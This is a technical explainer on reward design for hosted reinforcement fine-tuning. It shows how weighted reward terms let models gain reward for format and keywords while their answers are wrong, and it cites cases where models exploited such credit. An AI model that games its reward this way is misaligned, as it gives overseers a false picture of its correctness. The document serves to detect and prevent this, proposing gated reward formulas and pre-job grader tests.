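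Microsoft's guide describes only the average training and validation rewards, the number of reasoning tokens and automatic evaluations at regular intervals. Microsoft's customers may need to grade checkpoints (saved copies of the model) or sampled answers for correctness separately. A convenient time to do this is when the service pauses a job because its cost has reached $5,000, since the customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint.

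Bedrock's graphs show average reward, answer length, how varied the model's outputs are, and the size of the updates. The AWS post on Lambda gives a log query that averages the scores for correctness, format, safety and conciseness separately over five-minute intervals. The query works only if the customer's function logs those scores, and the post's sample function for checking answers logs only the total.

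Validation scores are a poor safeguard here. Microsoft warns of reward hacking when training and validation rewards diverge, and AWS warns of overfitting when validation reward falls while training reward rises. But a model that has learned a format also uses it on new prompts, so both rewards rise together and neither warning applies. Both companies also advise comparing the scores with the quality of the answers, which would catch the problem.

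Some automatic features also depend on the total reward. OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward, which might have the most reliable format rather than the most correct answers. By default, Bedrock stops a job when validation performance levels off, so the job could end after the easy terms saturate but before correctness begins to improve. A customer who sees a flat correctness curve can turn off early stopping on Bedrock, or pause an OpenAI job to save the current model.

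### What providers advise

Little has been published about this failure in hosted services. The guides from OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS warn about reward hacking in general, but they don't document a customer's job in which training mostly improved an easy term. The closest example is AWS's run on school word problems. The reward rose from about 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9, the validation reward levelled off near 0.88 after about 40 steps, and answers shortened from 625 tokens to 400. AWS presents this as healthy training, and it probably was. But AWS recommends scoring both format and correctness on such tasks and gives no separate curves for them, so readers can't tell from the total reward how much of the gain came from better arithmetic.

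Some of the advice could make the problem worse. In its post on Lambda, AWS recommends awarding points for proper structure "even when the final answer is incorrect", so that rewards rise smoothly. This creates a format term that does not depend on correctness. The post's sample code has a setting for this credit, but its default is zero, so as written the code rewards only correct answers. AWS also says that scoring several qualities prevents the model from exploiting shortcuts, and Microsoft lists partial credit across outcome, tool use and safety as a remedy for reward hacking. Extra terms can close particular loopholes, but in Verma's search agent and in the code-optimization runs of Chambon and colleagues, the models exploited credit that a wrong answer could earn.

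Other advice fits the research better. OpenAI tells customers to make tasks hard to guess and warns that a model with a 0% success rate can't improve through reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft says the method isn't suited to style or formatting and recommends prompts, supervised training or structured outputs instead. Structured outputs force the model's answer to follow a schema, a machine-readable description of the layout. OpenAI and Microsoft let customers attach a schema to a training job. If the schema covers everything the format term checks, every answer passes and the customer can delete the term.

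### Redesigning a 0.4/0.3/0.3 reward

Under the 0.4/0.3/0.3 formula, a wrong answer with the right format and keywords earns 0.6, while a correct answer with neither earns 0.4. The wrong answer therefore gets the larger advantage under any of the normalization rules above. In a group of eight with one correct answer that lacks the format and keywords, three wrong answers that have both, and four that fail everything, GRPO would give the correct answer +0.44 and each of the three wrong answers with the format and keywords +1.15.

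The customer could raise the weight on correctness above 0.5, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the correct answer in this group gets +1.61 and the compliant ones get +0.75, but wrong answers still gain from compliance.

A gate removes that credit. The table compares four formulas, where $c$, $f$ and $k$ are the scores for correctness, format and keywords. The last column gives the accuracy the model must keep for obeying both rules to raise its expected reward, assuming it is correct 50% of the time when it ignores both.

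| Formula | Wrong but compliant | Correct but non-compliant | Accuracy needed for compliance to raise the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4c + 0.3f + 0.3k$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| $0.6c + 0.2f + 0.2k$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | None |
| $c\,(0.4 + 0.3f + 0.3k)$ | 0 | 0.4 | Above 20% |
| $c\,(0.8 + 0.1f + 0.1k)$ | 0 | 0.8 | Above 40% |

Under both sums, the model gets a higher reward by complying even if it stops answering correctly altogether. Gating with the old weights is better, but a model could still increase its reward while losing more than half of its correct answers. The last formula gives correctness stronger priority, because complying increases the reward only if the model loses less than a fifth of its correct answers.

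The customer can enter this formula directly in a multigrader:

`correctness * (0.8 + 0.1 * format + 0.1 * keywords)`

If a judge scores correctness between 0 and 1, a half-right answer would collect half of the compliance bonus. Rounding down can create a stricter threshold:

`0.8 * correctness + floor(correctness + 0.2) * (0.1 * format + 0.1 * keywords)`

The `floor` expression equals 1 when the judge's score is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A partly right answer that scores below 0.8 still earns partial credit for correctness, in line with OpenAI's advice to give smooth scores, but it earns nothing for compliance. On Bedrock, the customer writes the same rule in the Lambda function and should log the three raw scores as well as the total.

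The gate also makes the total reward easier to interpret. If correctness is yes-or-no, the total under $c\,(0.8 + 0.1f + 0.1k)$ is between 0.8 and 1 times the share of correct answers, so a total of 0.61 means that between 61% and 76% of answers are correct. Validation scores and checkpoint selection then follow correctness closely, even if the service doesn't show a separate curve for each part of the reward.

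The new formula removes most of the early training on format and keywords. At the starting pass rates above, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the push on format falls from 0.072 to 0.0024, while the push on correctness rises from 0.036 to 0.080. If the service samples eight answers per prompt and every prompt is equally hard, 43% of groups contain no correct answer at the start, and the model learns nothing from them. The old formula would have used most of those groups to train compliance. A weaker starting model would produce more such groups, so the customer should raise its accuracy before adding the gate.

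Wrong answers may also stay badly formatted for longer, which matters if the customer's software has to parse every answer. The model often can't tell in advance which answers will be right, so it will probably carry over much of the format it learns from correct answers to wrong ones, but a schema is more reliable.

The total reward starts lower, at about 0.09 instead of 0.31. AWS treats a reward that levels off below 0.15 as a warning sign, and a gated job could stay below that level for some time while correctness slowly improves. The customer should compare the correctness curve with its starting value and ignore the earlier job's total.

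A change to the formula is easy to test. OpenAI's *Alpha* reference describes a call that runs a grader on a sample answer and returns the total and the separate scores. On the other services, a customer can do the same with a few lines of code. Four handmade answers are enough, one for each combination of correct or wrong and compliant or non-compliant. If the wrong but compliant answer outscores the correct but non-compliant one, the formula needs changing before the job starts.
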